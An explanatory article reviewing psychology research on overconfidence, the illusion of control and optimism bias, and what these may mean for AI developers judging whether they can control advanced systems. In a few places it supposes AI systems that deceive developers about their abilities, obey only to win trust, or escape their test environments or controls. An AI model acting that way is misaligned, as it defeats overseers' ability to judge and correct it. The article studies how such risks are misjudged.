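# Cognitive biases that may lead AI researchers to overestimate their control of advanced systems

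## What it means to overestimate control, and how that is measured

The people who build AI systems also judge whether those systems are safe to run, including how much testing a model needs, which safeguards are good enough, and whether they could stop the system if it misbehaved. Some writers on AI risk argue that these judgments may be too hopeful, and that cognitive biases can help explain why. Cognitive biases are errors of judgment that lean in a predictable direction, so they add up over many judgments instead of cancelling out as random errors tend to.

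This argument depends on three separate claims: that a given bias exists, that AI researchers have it, and that it makes them too optimistic about control. Evidence for one gives little support to the others. Psychologists can demonstrate a bias in students answering trivia questions without learning whether engineers show it when they judge a system they test every day. AI researchers could also share a bias that makes them too pessimistic. And developers could be more optimistic than outsiders without reasoning any worse, because people who think AI can be controlled are more willing to take jobs building it. That would be a selection effect, a pattern caused by who joins a group rather than by how its members think.

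Control of an AI system is the ability of its developers or operators to direct, limit, correct or stop what it does. They may have some of these abilities without the others. An operator may be able to shut down a chatbot within seconds but have little idea what it will answer next. The operator of an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or sending email, may have a working off switch but use it too late to stop an email from being sent. A developer can therefore be right about one part of control and far too optimistic about another, so anyone who claims that developers overestimate control needs to say which part they overestimate and by how much.

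### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists usually treat this error as a form of overconfidence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of that word. Overestimation is thinking that one's ability, success or level of control is greater than it is. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right, for example by giving ranges that are too narrow.

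A company overestimates its control if it believes its monitoring catches 95% of an agent's forbidden actions when it catches 80%. A company overplaces itself if it ranks its safeguards above everyone else's when half its rivals have better ones. An engineer is overprecise if her "90% certain" ranges miss the true number of failures half the time, and this can happen whether she guesses too many failures or too few.

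Moore and Healy gave 82 people eighteen ten-question quizzes of varying difficulty to see how these errors relate. Participants assigned probabilities to every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 on average and believed they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. Their comparisons with other people showed the opposite pattern, as they overrated their relative performance on easy quizzes and underrated it on hard ones. Only overprecision appeared throughout. The ranges that participants held with about 90% confidence contained the true score 73% of the time. Feedback after every round did not make them better at estimating their own scores.

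Research on control shows a similar reversal. Moore and Healy cite reviews which found that people overestimate their control mostly when they have little of it, and experiments in which people with a lot of control underestimated it. The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in 1975, with experiments on games of chance, to describe the tendency to expect more influence over an outcome than one has.

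Some of this pattern needs no wishful thinking at all. In Moore and Healy's model a person starts with an expectation, receives imperfect evidence, and sensibly settles somewhere between the two:

estimate = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × new evidence

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the evidence is noisier. Suppose an engineer knows that a safeguard worked 90% of the time on earlier systems. Tests on a new system suggest 50%, which is the true rate, but the tests are noisy, so she gives them half the weight and estimates 70%. Her estimate is 20 points too high, even though she reasoned correctly from the evidence she had. If the new system had been easier to control than the old ones, the same reasoning would have made her estimate too low.

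This makes the charge of bias less straightforward, but the concern remains. If each generation of AI systems is harder to control than the one before, people who base their expectations on the previous generation will be too optimistic each time, until they learn to expect the decline in control.

### Scoring a safety reviewer

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a reviewer says "99% sure this is safe" about each of 200 systems and is wrong about 12, the stated error rate was 1% but the actual rate was 6%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the cases are independent, a reviewer with a true error rate of 1% would be wrong about 12 or more of 200 systems only about once in a million sets of 200.

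The Brier score summarizes a record like this in a single number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that the system is safe and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the system was safe and 0 if it was not. A lower score is better. The 188 correct judgments contribute 0.01² each and the 12 wrong ones 0.99² each, for an average of 0.059. The logarithmic score averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to the actual outcome. This is about 0.01 for each correct judgment and 4.6 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.286.

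The table holds the record fixed at 12 failures in 200 and changes only what the reviewer said.

| Stated confidence that each system is safe | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.056 | 0.227 |
| 99% | 0.059 | 0.286 |
| 99.9% | 0.060 | 0.415 |
| 100% | 0.060 | infinite |

The Brier column hardly changes because the score's miscalibration term is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. For a reviewer who says 99% when the actual frequency is 94%, the gap is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. Someone who said 55% about things that happen half the time would get the same 0.0025. That is a small mistake, whereas saying 99% for 94% understates the failure rate sixfold. The logarithmic score is sensitive to that ratio, and it penalizes the 99% reviewer about twelve times as much as the person who said 55%.

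So a good overall Brier score is weak evidence that the systems someone rates "99% safe" turn out to be safe 99% of the time. The logarithmic score has a different drawback, because a single wrong forecast made with 100% confidence makes it infinite, however good the other forecasts are.

Under both formulas, people do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. For that reason, Moore and Healy paid their participants by a rule from the same family as the Brier score. Participants earned $2 for complete confidence in the right score and nothing for complete confidence in a wrong one.

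Calibration is also only part of good judgment. A reviewer who said 94% about all 200 systems would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find the twelve bad ones.

The example leaves one ambiguity, because on a yes-or-no question, being too sure of "safe" is both overestimation and overprecision. Moore and Healy make this criticism of most research on overestimation, roughly three quarters of which used questions about single items. Asking the reviewer how many of the 200 systems will fail would separate the two errors. "Two, and surely no more than five" and "Two, but it could be twenty" are both too low, but only the first is also too certain. A reviewer who gave the second answer would probably have kept some precautions that a reviewer who gave the first would have dropped.

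Errors as large as the reviewer's are common in laboratory studies. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment in which people answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 98% sure of. About 20 of the correct answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In another experiment it cites, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. A reviewer who has spent months with a system ought to do better than people answering quiz questions on unfamiliar facts, but how much better would have to be measured.

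### Who proposed which biases

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote his chapter about catastrophes in general, from asteroids to nanotechnology. He discussed about ten findings from psychology, including hindsight bias, anchoring on irrelevant numbers, neglect of scale and the tendency of bystanders to wait for each other to act. A few of these findings are directly relevant to control.

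People overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. If a plan for controlling an AI system depends on seven independent steps, each 90% likely to work, the plan has a 48% chance of working. Yudkowsky similarly warns against detailed reassurances, because each added detail makes the story sound more convincing but is one more thing that can fail.

He also describes motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. People who reason this way accept a claim they like if it is consistent with the evidence, but accept one they dislike only if the evidence rules out the alternatives.

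Under the affect heuristic, people who have a generally good feeling about a technology see less risk in it. Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. He expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and at first it caused him no anxiety at all. He came to think that the most powerful technologies carried the hardest risks only after working through the problems in detail.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, drafted a more pointed list in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival. He was concerned with systems that humanity could not stop from transforming the world once someone had deployed them. Developers might fail to notice that they had built such a system, he thought, because of the illusion of control or because of scope insensitivity, the habit of reacting to a huge risk much as one reacts to a moderate one. Other biases could lead developers to trust such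 a system too much:

- escalation of commitment, or carrying on with a failing design because so much has gone into it;
- mere exposure, the liking that grows from simply being around something;
- optimism bias, the belief that bad outcomes are likelier to strike other people.

Critch knew that many famous results in psychology had failed to replicate, so he chose well-supported effects. He relied on a statistical review of 53 experiments for the illusion of control and one of 208 experiments for mere exposure. The list never appeared in the agenda. A prospective co-author wanted it removed, arguing that academic AI researchers would not know cognitive science, and Critch published it himself some years later.

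The longest catalogue is a more recent paper, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025), which covers about twenty biases and suggests how each might affect developers, policymakers and the public. Roy-Stang and Davies suspect that competition worsens the illusion of control, which would make developers racing to release a product especially prone to it. Their evidence for this comes from financial trading. They also discuss restraint bias, people's tendency to overestimate their self-control. For example, workers who are sure they will check an AI system's output may stop checking once it saves them effort.

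None of these authors measured a bias in AI researchers. Yudkowsky and Critch extrapolated from findings about other people, such as the students, physicians and geotechnical engineers in the studies Yudkowsky cites. Roy-Stang and Davies say they picked biases for "perceived relevance to alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They propose an experiment on the illusion of control, in which people would play a game with several AI partners that follow instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, then rate how much control they had over each. Ratings well above the true figures would be direct evidence of the illusion, at least for players in a game.

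Of the listed biases, only the illusion of control and restraint bias by definition involve too much faith in control. Critch notes that scope insensitivity can make people overrate a risk as well as underrate it. Roy-Stang and Davies point out that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger of AI, and that a handful of safety failures may persuade people that AI is uncontrollable even when such failures are rare. They decline to generalise about optimism and pessimism because people show both and the balance depends on circumstances.

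Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before he moved to AI alignment, makes a similar argument in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. He argues that bias has the most influence where direct evidence is scarce, and evidence about future AI is very scarce. The motive could be the wish for a bright future or pride in being someone who faces up to doom. The effects he reports are moderate. In studies of political opinion, people rate an argument roughly 8 to 16% better when it suits them. He expects such effects to compound because the same bias also affects what people choose to read and what they remember. That is plausible, but his estimate of the combined effect is a rough guess, and the participants in the underlying studies were mostly students and people paid small sums to take part online.

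### When "overconfident" only means "wrong"

Some participants in debates about AI risk complain that people say "overconfident" when they only mean "incorrect". *elifland's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, lists several things the word may mean, including a probability too far from 50%, an estimate that is too high, an arrogant manner and an unwillingness to change one's mind. Few of these are biases in the psychological sense.

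The objection matters in practice because making AI developers slightly less confident about everything may well leave their decisions unchanged. A manager who was 90% confident that early AI systems would help solve later safety problems may well make the same decisions at 80%. If the belief is wrong, the mistake is in the manager's understanding of future AI, which lowering the percentage does not correct. Too little confidence can also lead to lax precautions, since some developers feel so unsure about what future systems will be like that they prefer to wait and see.

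The same confusion arises when people explain failures. The online chapter *Overconfidence* notes that people who blame a disaster on overconfidence have rarely assessed it beforehand, and that they often use evidence of one form of overconfidence to support a story about another. For example, the finding that most drivers rate themselves above average doesn't explain why a corporate merger went badly. Similarly, if an AI system escapes its controls after its developers called it safe, they were wrong about that system, but this alone doesn't show that they were overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated reviewer who is 99% sure that each system is safe will be wrong about one in a hundred on average.

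To show a bias, researchers need a long series of probability judgments, recorded before the outcomes and scored afterwards, with errors mostly in one direction. A reviewer who is too optimistic about control would be wrong more often when calling systems "99% safe" than when calling them "99% unsafe". If both verdicts were wrong too often but at the same rate, the reviewer would be overconfident but not biased toward optimism. To attribute the error to motivated reasoning, researchers would also need judges who saw the same evidence and had nothing to gain from the answer.

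That is a high bar, and the missing scores leave open whether developers are well calibrated. This is a reason to follow Yudkowsky's advice on accusations of bias, which is to show that a person has the facts wrong before asking what psychology might have led to the mistake.

### Why judgments about control rarely get a score

The statement "We are confident in our safeguards" can't be scored for accuracy because it gives no probability, date, or agreed test of failure. A developer could easily fix this by stating, for example, a 2% chance that a particular agent will reach the internet from its test environment before June. Few public assurances take this form.

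Good behaviour is harder to score than bad behaviour, because a system that has never broken its limits may be under control or may never have had occasion to break them. Critch raised the possibility of a system that deceives its developers about what it can do, and Roy-Stang and Davies admit that their proposed game would not detect an AI partner that obeyed only to win trust. Each success with such a system would make the estimate of control less accurate.

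Acting on a judgment can also make it impossible to check. When a reviewer calls a system unsafe and the company shelves it, nobody finds out whether the reviewer was right. Yudkowsky describes a recruiter who thinks highly of his own skill because the people he hired did well, but who never sees how the candidates he rejected would have done. Similarly, a record of released systems doesn't show how the shelved ones would have behaved.

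The samples are also small. A reviewer who states 99% confidence but has a true failure rate of 6% still has a 54% chance of reviewing ten systems without a miss. Collecting 200 verdicts on comparable systems could take many years, and by then the systems would have changed so much that the reviewer's record might be of little use for judging their accuracy on new ones.

There can be no record of the worst outcomes to learn from because, as Yudkowsky points out, humanity has never been through an extinction. People also tend to treat the small hazards they remember as an upper limit on how large a hazard could be. He cites research on flood plains, where managers assumed they didn't need to worry about floods bigger than the largest recent one. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people became less careful and average yearly damage rose. Developers who have dealt with many minor failures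 of control could likewise become falsely confident that they can handle major ones, though nobody has tested whether they do.

Forecasts can still be scored on smaller questions, such as whether an agent will obey a stop command or whether a safeguard will survive a week of determined attack. AI developers do not yet have long public records of such forecasts. Gamblers, traders and engineers have better records, so much of the evidence about misjudged control comes from them.

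## The illusion of control in lottery players and London traders

In Langer's best-known experiment, described by Clark and Wohl (2021) in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven of them chose their card. The experimenter gave each of another 26 workers a card matching one chosen by somebody in the first group. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy back each ticket at whatever price its owner named. People who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although choosing a ticket did not improve its chance of winning.

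Langer thought that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance looks like a game of skill. Over six studies she identified four features that could cause the confusion, which were choice, familiarity, involvement and competition. People were less willing to give up tickets with familiar symbols, and they bet more on drawing the higher card when their opponent seemed nervous. To test involvement, Langer told some people their three lottery numbers over successive days and told others all three at once. She then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. In a companion paper, Langer and Jane Roth added that an early run of successes could raise people's sense of control.

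Suzanne Thompson and colleagues later proposed a simpler rule, the control heuristic, in which people judge their control by whether they intended an outcome and whether they see a connection between it and their action. The rule usually works, because when someone flips a switch to turn on a light and the light comes on, they have normally caused it. It fails when the outcome they wanted would have happened anyway.

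Some slot machines have a stop button that can't affect the result, which the machine fixes when the reels start to spin. But a player who presses it hoping for a win, and then wins, has both the intention and the apparent connection that people use to judge control under Thompson's rule. Clark and Wohl say that many gamblers feel a compelling sense of agency at that moment. Relying on the rule can also lead people to miss control they do have, if the effects of their actions come late or are not the ones they wanted.

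### Whether choosing a ticket changes what people believe

An asking price is only indirect evidence of what the seller believes about the odds. Langer's office workers may have wanted more for a card because it showed a player they liked, or because they would have hated to sell a ticket and then see it win. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered a small payment to anyone who would exchange theirs for another. Fewer than half agreed, whereas more than 90% accepted the same offer for pens. Control experiments ruled out that students overestimated their own ticket's chances, and Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that they feared regret. These students had not chosen their tickets, so the result doesn't directly explain the price gap in Langer's experiment, but regret could still account for it if people expect to feel worse about giving up something they picked themselves.

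For his list, Critch relied on Paul Presson and Victor Benassi's 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments. They found an overall effect, but noted that few of the experiments had measured belief in control directly. Pooling the experiments made the average more precise but did not fix this limitation.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, measured people's beliefs directly in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan of analysis before collecting the data. In the first, 794 people chose or were given three numbers from one to six and rated how likely they felt they were to win. On a nine-point scale, choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. The result was the same when participants bet real money, when the odds were hard to work out, and when chocolates replaced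 the lottery tickets.

The measures behind such results may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect. Klusowski and colleagues checked this with a version of the lottery in which some numbers had better odds than others, so that choosing helped. Choosers then bet $0.25 on average and non-choosers $0.20. When all the numbers had the same odds, both groups bet $0.18.

A small effect did appear when participants estimated the probability that their box, out of two, three or four, held a prize. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and people who were assigned one gave it 32.1%. Most participants in these experiments gave exactly the chance level, so a minority produced the difference. Klusowski and colleagues then asked some people for their estimates before they had a box. These people rated their favoured box as highly before choosing as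 others did after choosing. Some people apparently believed from the start that a particular box, such as the middle one, was luckier. They took that box if they could choose, but usually got a different one if it was assigned.

This has a close parallel in AI development. If engineers rate a safeguard they chose above one a manager assigned them, choosing it may not have affected their judgment. They may have chosen it because they already thought it was better, and they may have been right.

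Other results are more favourable to Langer. Michael Wohl, who co-wrote the gambling review, had earlier found with a colleague, in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), that choice raised both people's sense of being lucky and their perceived chance of winning. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Langer and Roth experiment online and found that early wins made people rate their own ability higher, though by less than in the original. Clark and Wohl also object that the recent experiments asked ordinary people to make trivial guesses. Real lottery players choose birthdays and other numbers that mean something to them, and questionnaire studies find that people with gambling problems hold more illusory beliefs about control.

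Choice therefore looks like the weakest of the proposed causes, even though the experiment that made the illusion famous was about choice. There is better evidence that early success causes the illusion, which matters for AI developers because their instructions succeed far more often than lottery players win.

### Traders pressing keys that did nothing

Traders are a closer comparison for engineers than lottery players, who are amateurs and have no control over the outcome. Traders work full time on problems where skill has some effect and luck has a large one, and their profits and losses give them frequent feedback.

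*Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003) reports on 107 traders who did a computer task designed to measure the illusion of control. *Illusion of Control* (De Palma, 2007) reposts a column by Mark Gilbert of Bloomberg that describes what appears to be this task. A line on a chart moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds, and the traders were told that pressing the Z, X or C key might affect it. Afterwards they said how much influence they thought they'd had. The keys had no effect. Some traders realised this, while others were convinced they had been fully in control.

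Traders who scored higher on the illusion of control tended to earn less and to get worse performance ratings from their managers. *Noise trading and the management of operational risk* (Willman, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 2006), a later paper by the same team, gives more detail. The sample was 118 traders and trader-managers in the London offices of four investment banks. All but two were men, and more than half earned over £300,000 a year. In a regression that also included experience, job level, education and personality, the coefficient for illusion of control was −0.28, meaning that traders whose illusion score was one standard deviation higher earned about 0.28 standard deviations less than otherwise similar colleagues. The link was about as strong as the one between extraversion and lower pay, and weaker than the one between experience and higher pay. The team had personality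 scores for only 64 traders, so the −0.28 estimate is fairly uncertain.

Accounts of the managers' ratings conflict. Willman and colleagues write that traders with a stronger illusion of control got lower ratings for risk management and market analysis. The passage quoted in Gilbert's column reports no link with risk management or analytical ability, though it does report lower profits on the trader's desk. Both accounts report that these traders earned less.

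Willman and colleagues argue that the illusion of control makes traders overconfident, which leads them to trade too much and get worse results. This is possible, but the data are only correlations, and poor analytical ability could both lower a trader's pay and make it harder to notice that the keys did nothing. Pay is also a rough measure of skill, because bonuses depended partly on how the team and the firm had done. It looks less likely that lucky traders came to feel powerful because of their winnings, since the best-paid traders should then have shown the strongest illusion, but they showed a weaker one than lower-paid traders.

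The study also compared traders only with each other, so it does not show that they are more prone to the illusion than other people. Nor does it show that they overrate their influence over real trades. There is some evidence that the tendency carries over between tasks. Clark and Wohl cite an experiment in which people with gambling problems overestimated how well a fictitious medicine worked, but that finding may not apply to traders.

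Interviews with the traders also suggest reasons for taking risks that don't involve an illusion of control. The banks calculated bonuses before the trading year was over, and 61% of the traders said they changed strategy significantly during the year. "Risk tolerance becomes infinite at the end of the year", one of them explained, because the last months no longer affected his bonus. Others admitted to trading out of boredom. Managers stepped in when a trader was losing money and mostly left the profitable ones alone. An outsider who saw only the trades could easily have attributed this risk-taking to overconfidence. Similarly, an AI company that releases a system with weak safeguards may understand the risk and accept it for commercial reasons.

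### People with real control may underestimate it

Participants had no control over the outcome in Langer's lotteries or in the traders' task. Nobody can believe they have less than no control, so any error in judging it had to be an overestimate. A person who judged control poorly, but without bias in either direction, would have appeared to have an illusion of control.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, tested what happens when people do have control. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, summarises one of their tasks, in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. Participants overestimated their control when the clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when the clicks worked 85% of the time, and judged it accurately when every click worked.

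Moore and Healy's formula for combining a prior expectation with new evidence gives the same pattern. Suppose people initially expect 50% control and give that expectation 40% of the weight. Someone with 15% real control will estimate 29%, which is 14 points too high, and someone with 85% will estimate 71%, which is 14 points too low. The accurate answers at 100% also fit this account, because people have little to guess about when a click always works.

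Other researchers have disputed data in some of Gino's other work. Gow (2023), in *The Gino-Colada Affair*, shows that one result in a different paper is not statistically significant without six contested rows. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators explain who handled the data in their joint papers, Don Moore writes that Gino handled all the files for the paper on control. Moore has since run a preregistered replication of the second of that paper's three studies, and the results largely matched the original. The central finding also agrees with the earlier reviews that Moore and Healy cite, so it doesn't depend solely on Gino's files.

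If this account is correct, the claim that people overestimate their control is too general. The pattern would still be bad for AI safety, since developers would overestimate their control when it is weak, which is when they most need to notice a problem. But advising developers to lower all their estimates of control would improve the ones that are too high and make the others worse. Better measurements of what their actions do would improve both.

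### Optimism bias and its critics

Optimism bias differs from the illusion of control because a person can expect things to go well without claiming any influence over them. In the classic study, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Since the average student can't have a below-average risk, this looked like proof of bias.

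Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, showed that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern. If a disease will strike 5% of people and everyone knows whether they will get it, 95% correctly say that their risk is below average. If everyone stated the difference from average in percentage points, the answers would average zero, because 95 people who are 5 points below the average balance 5 people who are 95 points above it. But researchers often use a short scale, such as −3 to +3. If the healthy majority answer −1 and the others +3, the average is −0.8, and the group appears optimistic although everyone has told the truth.

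Small samples make the problem worse. If a disease affects 5% of people, about 36% of random groups of 20 will contain nobody who will get it, and everyone in such a group can be right to claim a below-average risk. People also tend to overestimate the average risk of rare events, so a person who correctly judges her own risk of a rare disease will seem to be claiming a below-average risk.

Later experiments that controlled for these artefacts found no remaining optimism, and participants even tended to rate severe outcomes as more likely. This seriously weakens the standard evidence, which mostly consists of comparisons with an average person. People may still be too optimistic in some cases, and comparing their forecasts with what happens could reveal it.

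The critique applies to AI companies that rate themselves as safer than their competitors. Suppose one company in twenty will have a serious loss of control next year, and almost all the risk lies with that company. If all twenty say their risk is below average, nineteen are right. It would be more informative to ask each company to estimate its own probability of an incident, then compare the sum of the estimates with the number of incidents that occur.

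### What the accounts predict for AI developers

Ordinary work on an AI model includes all of Langer's cues. Developers choose the model's training data and write its instructions. They spend months getting to know it, correct its answers one at a time, and compete with other companies. Their work also meets the conditions of Thompson's rule, since they ask for a particular result and often see it within seconds.

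Unlike a lottery player, the developer does influence the outcome, so feeling in control is often justified. But the feeling may be just as strong when a change has done nothing. For example, a model might make a certain error in 20% of its runs. A developer sees the error, rewrites the instructions and runs the model three more times without the error. Even if the rewrite had no effect, there would be a 51% chance of three clean runs. But the developer intended the improvement and saw it follow the change, which is enough under Thompson's rule to feel responsible for it.

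Feeling in control may also reduce alarm. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients given a dial they believed could lower the carbon dioxide had fewer symptoms, although the dial did not work. An ineffective safeguard might calm developers in a similar way, though nobody has tested this.

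The accounts lead to different expectations about developers' estimates of their control.

| Account | Where real control is low | Where real control is high |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's skill cues | Too high, especially for people who have been closely involved | Unclear, because Langer studied games of chance |
| Thompson's control heuristic | Too high if wanted results happen to follow the developer's actions | Too low if the effects are delayed or hard to connect to the actions |
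| Imperfect estimates (Gino and colleagues) | Too high | Too low, unless the evidence is very clear |
| Existing beliefs (Klusowski and colleagues) | As accurate as the developer's beliefs beforehand, with nothing added by choice | The same |

The table has no row for optimism bias because that bias concerns how likely people think harm is, regardless of their level of control. If the bias exists, developers would underestimate harm in both columns.

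An experiment could separate some of these accounts, but it would have to include cases where people have little control. In the game that Roy-Stang and Davies propose, even the least obedient AI partner follows 80% of instructions. If people judge control as they did in the mouse-clicking task, they will rate it accurately or too low with every partner, and the experimenters might conclude that there is no illusion. Adding partners that obey 10% or 20% of the time would fix this. It would also help to have a second group watch recordings of the same sessions without giving instructions. Both groups would have the same evidence, so if the players gave higher ratings, their involvement would be the likely cause.

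## Engineers who predicted when an embankment would collapse

If a road embankment on soft clay is built too high, the clay gives way under its weight. In the 1970s Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven engineers to predict the height at which this would happen to a test embankment. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the seven as "internationally known" in geotechnical engineering, which deals with soil and foundations. Each engineer gave an estimate and a range around it that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

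The engineers were working on a problem from their own profession, whereas the London traders had pressed keys in an unfamiliar game. If all seven engineers had been well calibrated and their errors had been independent, three or four of the ranges should have contained the answer, and the chance that none would was (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128.

Accounts of the exercise differ on the confidence level of the engineers' ranges. A slide in the *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture* booklet (Baecher and Bonaparte, 2019) labels them "95% bounds", which would make the chance of seven misses about 1 in 1.3 billion. The 50% figure is more likely to be right, because Slovic and colleagues explain the task in words, while the slide was copied from someone else's lecture.

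Even 1 in 128 overstates the case, since the engineers' errors were probably not independent. Gregory Baecher, who gave the lecture with that slide, explains why in *Geotechnical Systems, Uncertainty, and Risk* (2023). Random errors in soil tests tend to average out, but a bias in the test itself, or in the formula that turns test results into soil strength, pushes every prediction that relies on it in the same direction. If the seven engineers used similar data and formulas, their predictions may have shared one large error.

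How much this matters depends on how closely the engineers' errors were related. If the errors followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5, seven calibrated engineers would all miss about 1 time in 20. If they all made the same error, they would all miss half the time, as often as a single engineer would.

The exercise is also too small to show how overconfident the engineers were. Even if the errors were independent, seven people whose 50% ranges contained the answer 35% of the time would all miss about 5% of the time. The seven misses are some evidence of overprecision, or too much certainty, but not of optimism, because a miss can be in either direction. An engineer whose whole range was too low erred on the side of caution by underestimating the embankment's strength, while one whose range was too high would have kept adding fill past the point of collapse.

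### Better estimates, narrower ranges

In a larger study, *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) compared experts with people who knew less. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, 40 questions. Half were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. Participants read that they should expect to miss about four of the 40 answers, then gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the correct answers.

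On questions that asked for a percentage, people's ranges contained the true value 44% of the time on their own subject and 41% of the time on other subjects, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions that asked for a quantity, such as a company's revenue, people did somewhat better on their own subject, at 43% against 36%.

The middle of an expert's range was closer to the truth than a novice's on both kinds of question. But on the percentage questions experts also gave narrower ranges, so these were no more likely to contain the truth. For example, if a novice is typically wrong by 20 points and gives ranges 20 points wide, and an expert is typically wrong by 10 points and gives ranges 10 points wide, their ranges will miss the truth equally often.

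The "experts" in this study answered questions about a workplace or campus they knew, and few of them made such estimates for a living. McKenzie and colleagues also review studies of professionals, some of whom did.

| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, petroleum and money-management professionals | 90% or 95% | typically 40–60% |
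| Currency experts and informed amateurs, forecasting a day or a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
| Auditors estimating account balances | 98% | 93% |

The auditors did far better than the others, but the experimenters had given them detailed training in probability and a chance to revise their answers. This makes it hard to know how much of their success came from knowing about auditing.

Widening everyone's ranges by the same factor could correct one group's overconfidence but badly overcorrect another's. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges that contained the answer 44% of the time would have to be about 2.8 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time, while the auditors' ranges would need to be only about 1.3 times as wide. Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently,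 because he sees the problem as psychological.

Narrow ranges may not be irrational, though. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people trade accuracy against informativeness. If someone asks for the population of the UK, "between 1 million and 1 billion" is certainly right but almost useless, so people offer a narrower range that might be wrong. This seems a reasonable account of ordinary conversation, but it is less reassuring in safety work. If a manager sets a safety margin using an engineer's 90% range, and that range is really an informative guess that contains the true value 44% of the time, the margin will be too small whether or not the engineer was irrational.

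Managers are likely to make this mistake. McKenzie and colleagues described the study to another 136 students and asked them to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts' ranges to contain the answer about 75% of the time and novices' ranges about 48% of the time. They were roughly right about the novices but greatly overrated the experts. Those experts included students like themselves, who had answered questions about their own university.

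### When knowledge does improve calibration

Knowledge helps more when people choose between two answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff studied this in *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* (1977), and Scott Plous summarises their results in his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In one experiment, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, about as often as chance, but their average confidence was 68%. In another, people who had read market reports predicted whether 12 stocks would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, but their average confidence was 65%.

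As people's accuracy rose, their overconfidence shrank. It disappeared when they were right about 80% of the time, and they were underconfident on even easier questions. Moore and Healy found much the same pattern with hard and easy quizzes.

Yes-or-no questions and questions that ask for a range may give different results because confidence in a yes-or-no answer can't go above 100%, so experts' accuracy can catch up with their confidence as they learn more. A range has no similar limit, and an expert can keep narrowing it as she learns.

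A more recent comparison, *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, covers climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts in these fields were less overconfident overall than non-experts. But on the questions they got wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts, so a colleague listening to them would have had no extra warning of a wrong answer.

These results suggest that an AI researcher's knowledge should improve her calibration on questions she can usually answer correctly. But everyone may be close to guessing about whether people can control systems much more capable than today's, and her expertise would improve her calibration much less on that question.

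### Causes of failure that experts did not list

Experts can also be too confident that they have thought of everything. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. The full version divided the reasons a car might fail to start into six groups, such as battery and fuel problems, and added a seventh branch for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have moved those failures into "all other problems".

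Ordinary participants should have assigned 47% of failures to that branch, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree, but they assigned 14%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience should have assigned 44% but assigned 22%, so they noticed more of what was missing but still overlooked half of it. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

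This error leans toward optimism, unlike the error in the embankment ranges. An AI developer might list the ways an agent could escape its test environment, block each one, and leave a small allowance for anything else. If developers resemble the mechanics, that allowance will be too small, even if they judged every item on the list correctly. It is hard to say how large the allowance should be, since nobody has the full tree for an AI system.

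### Feeling like an expert

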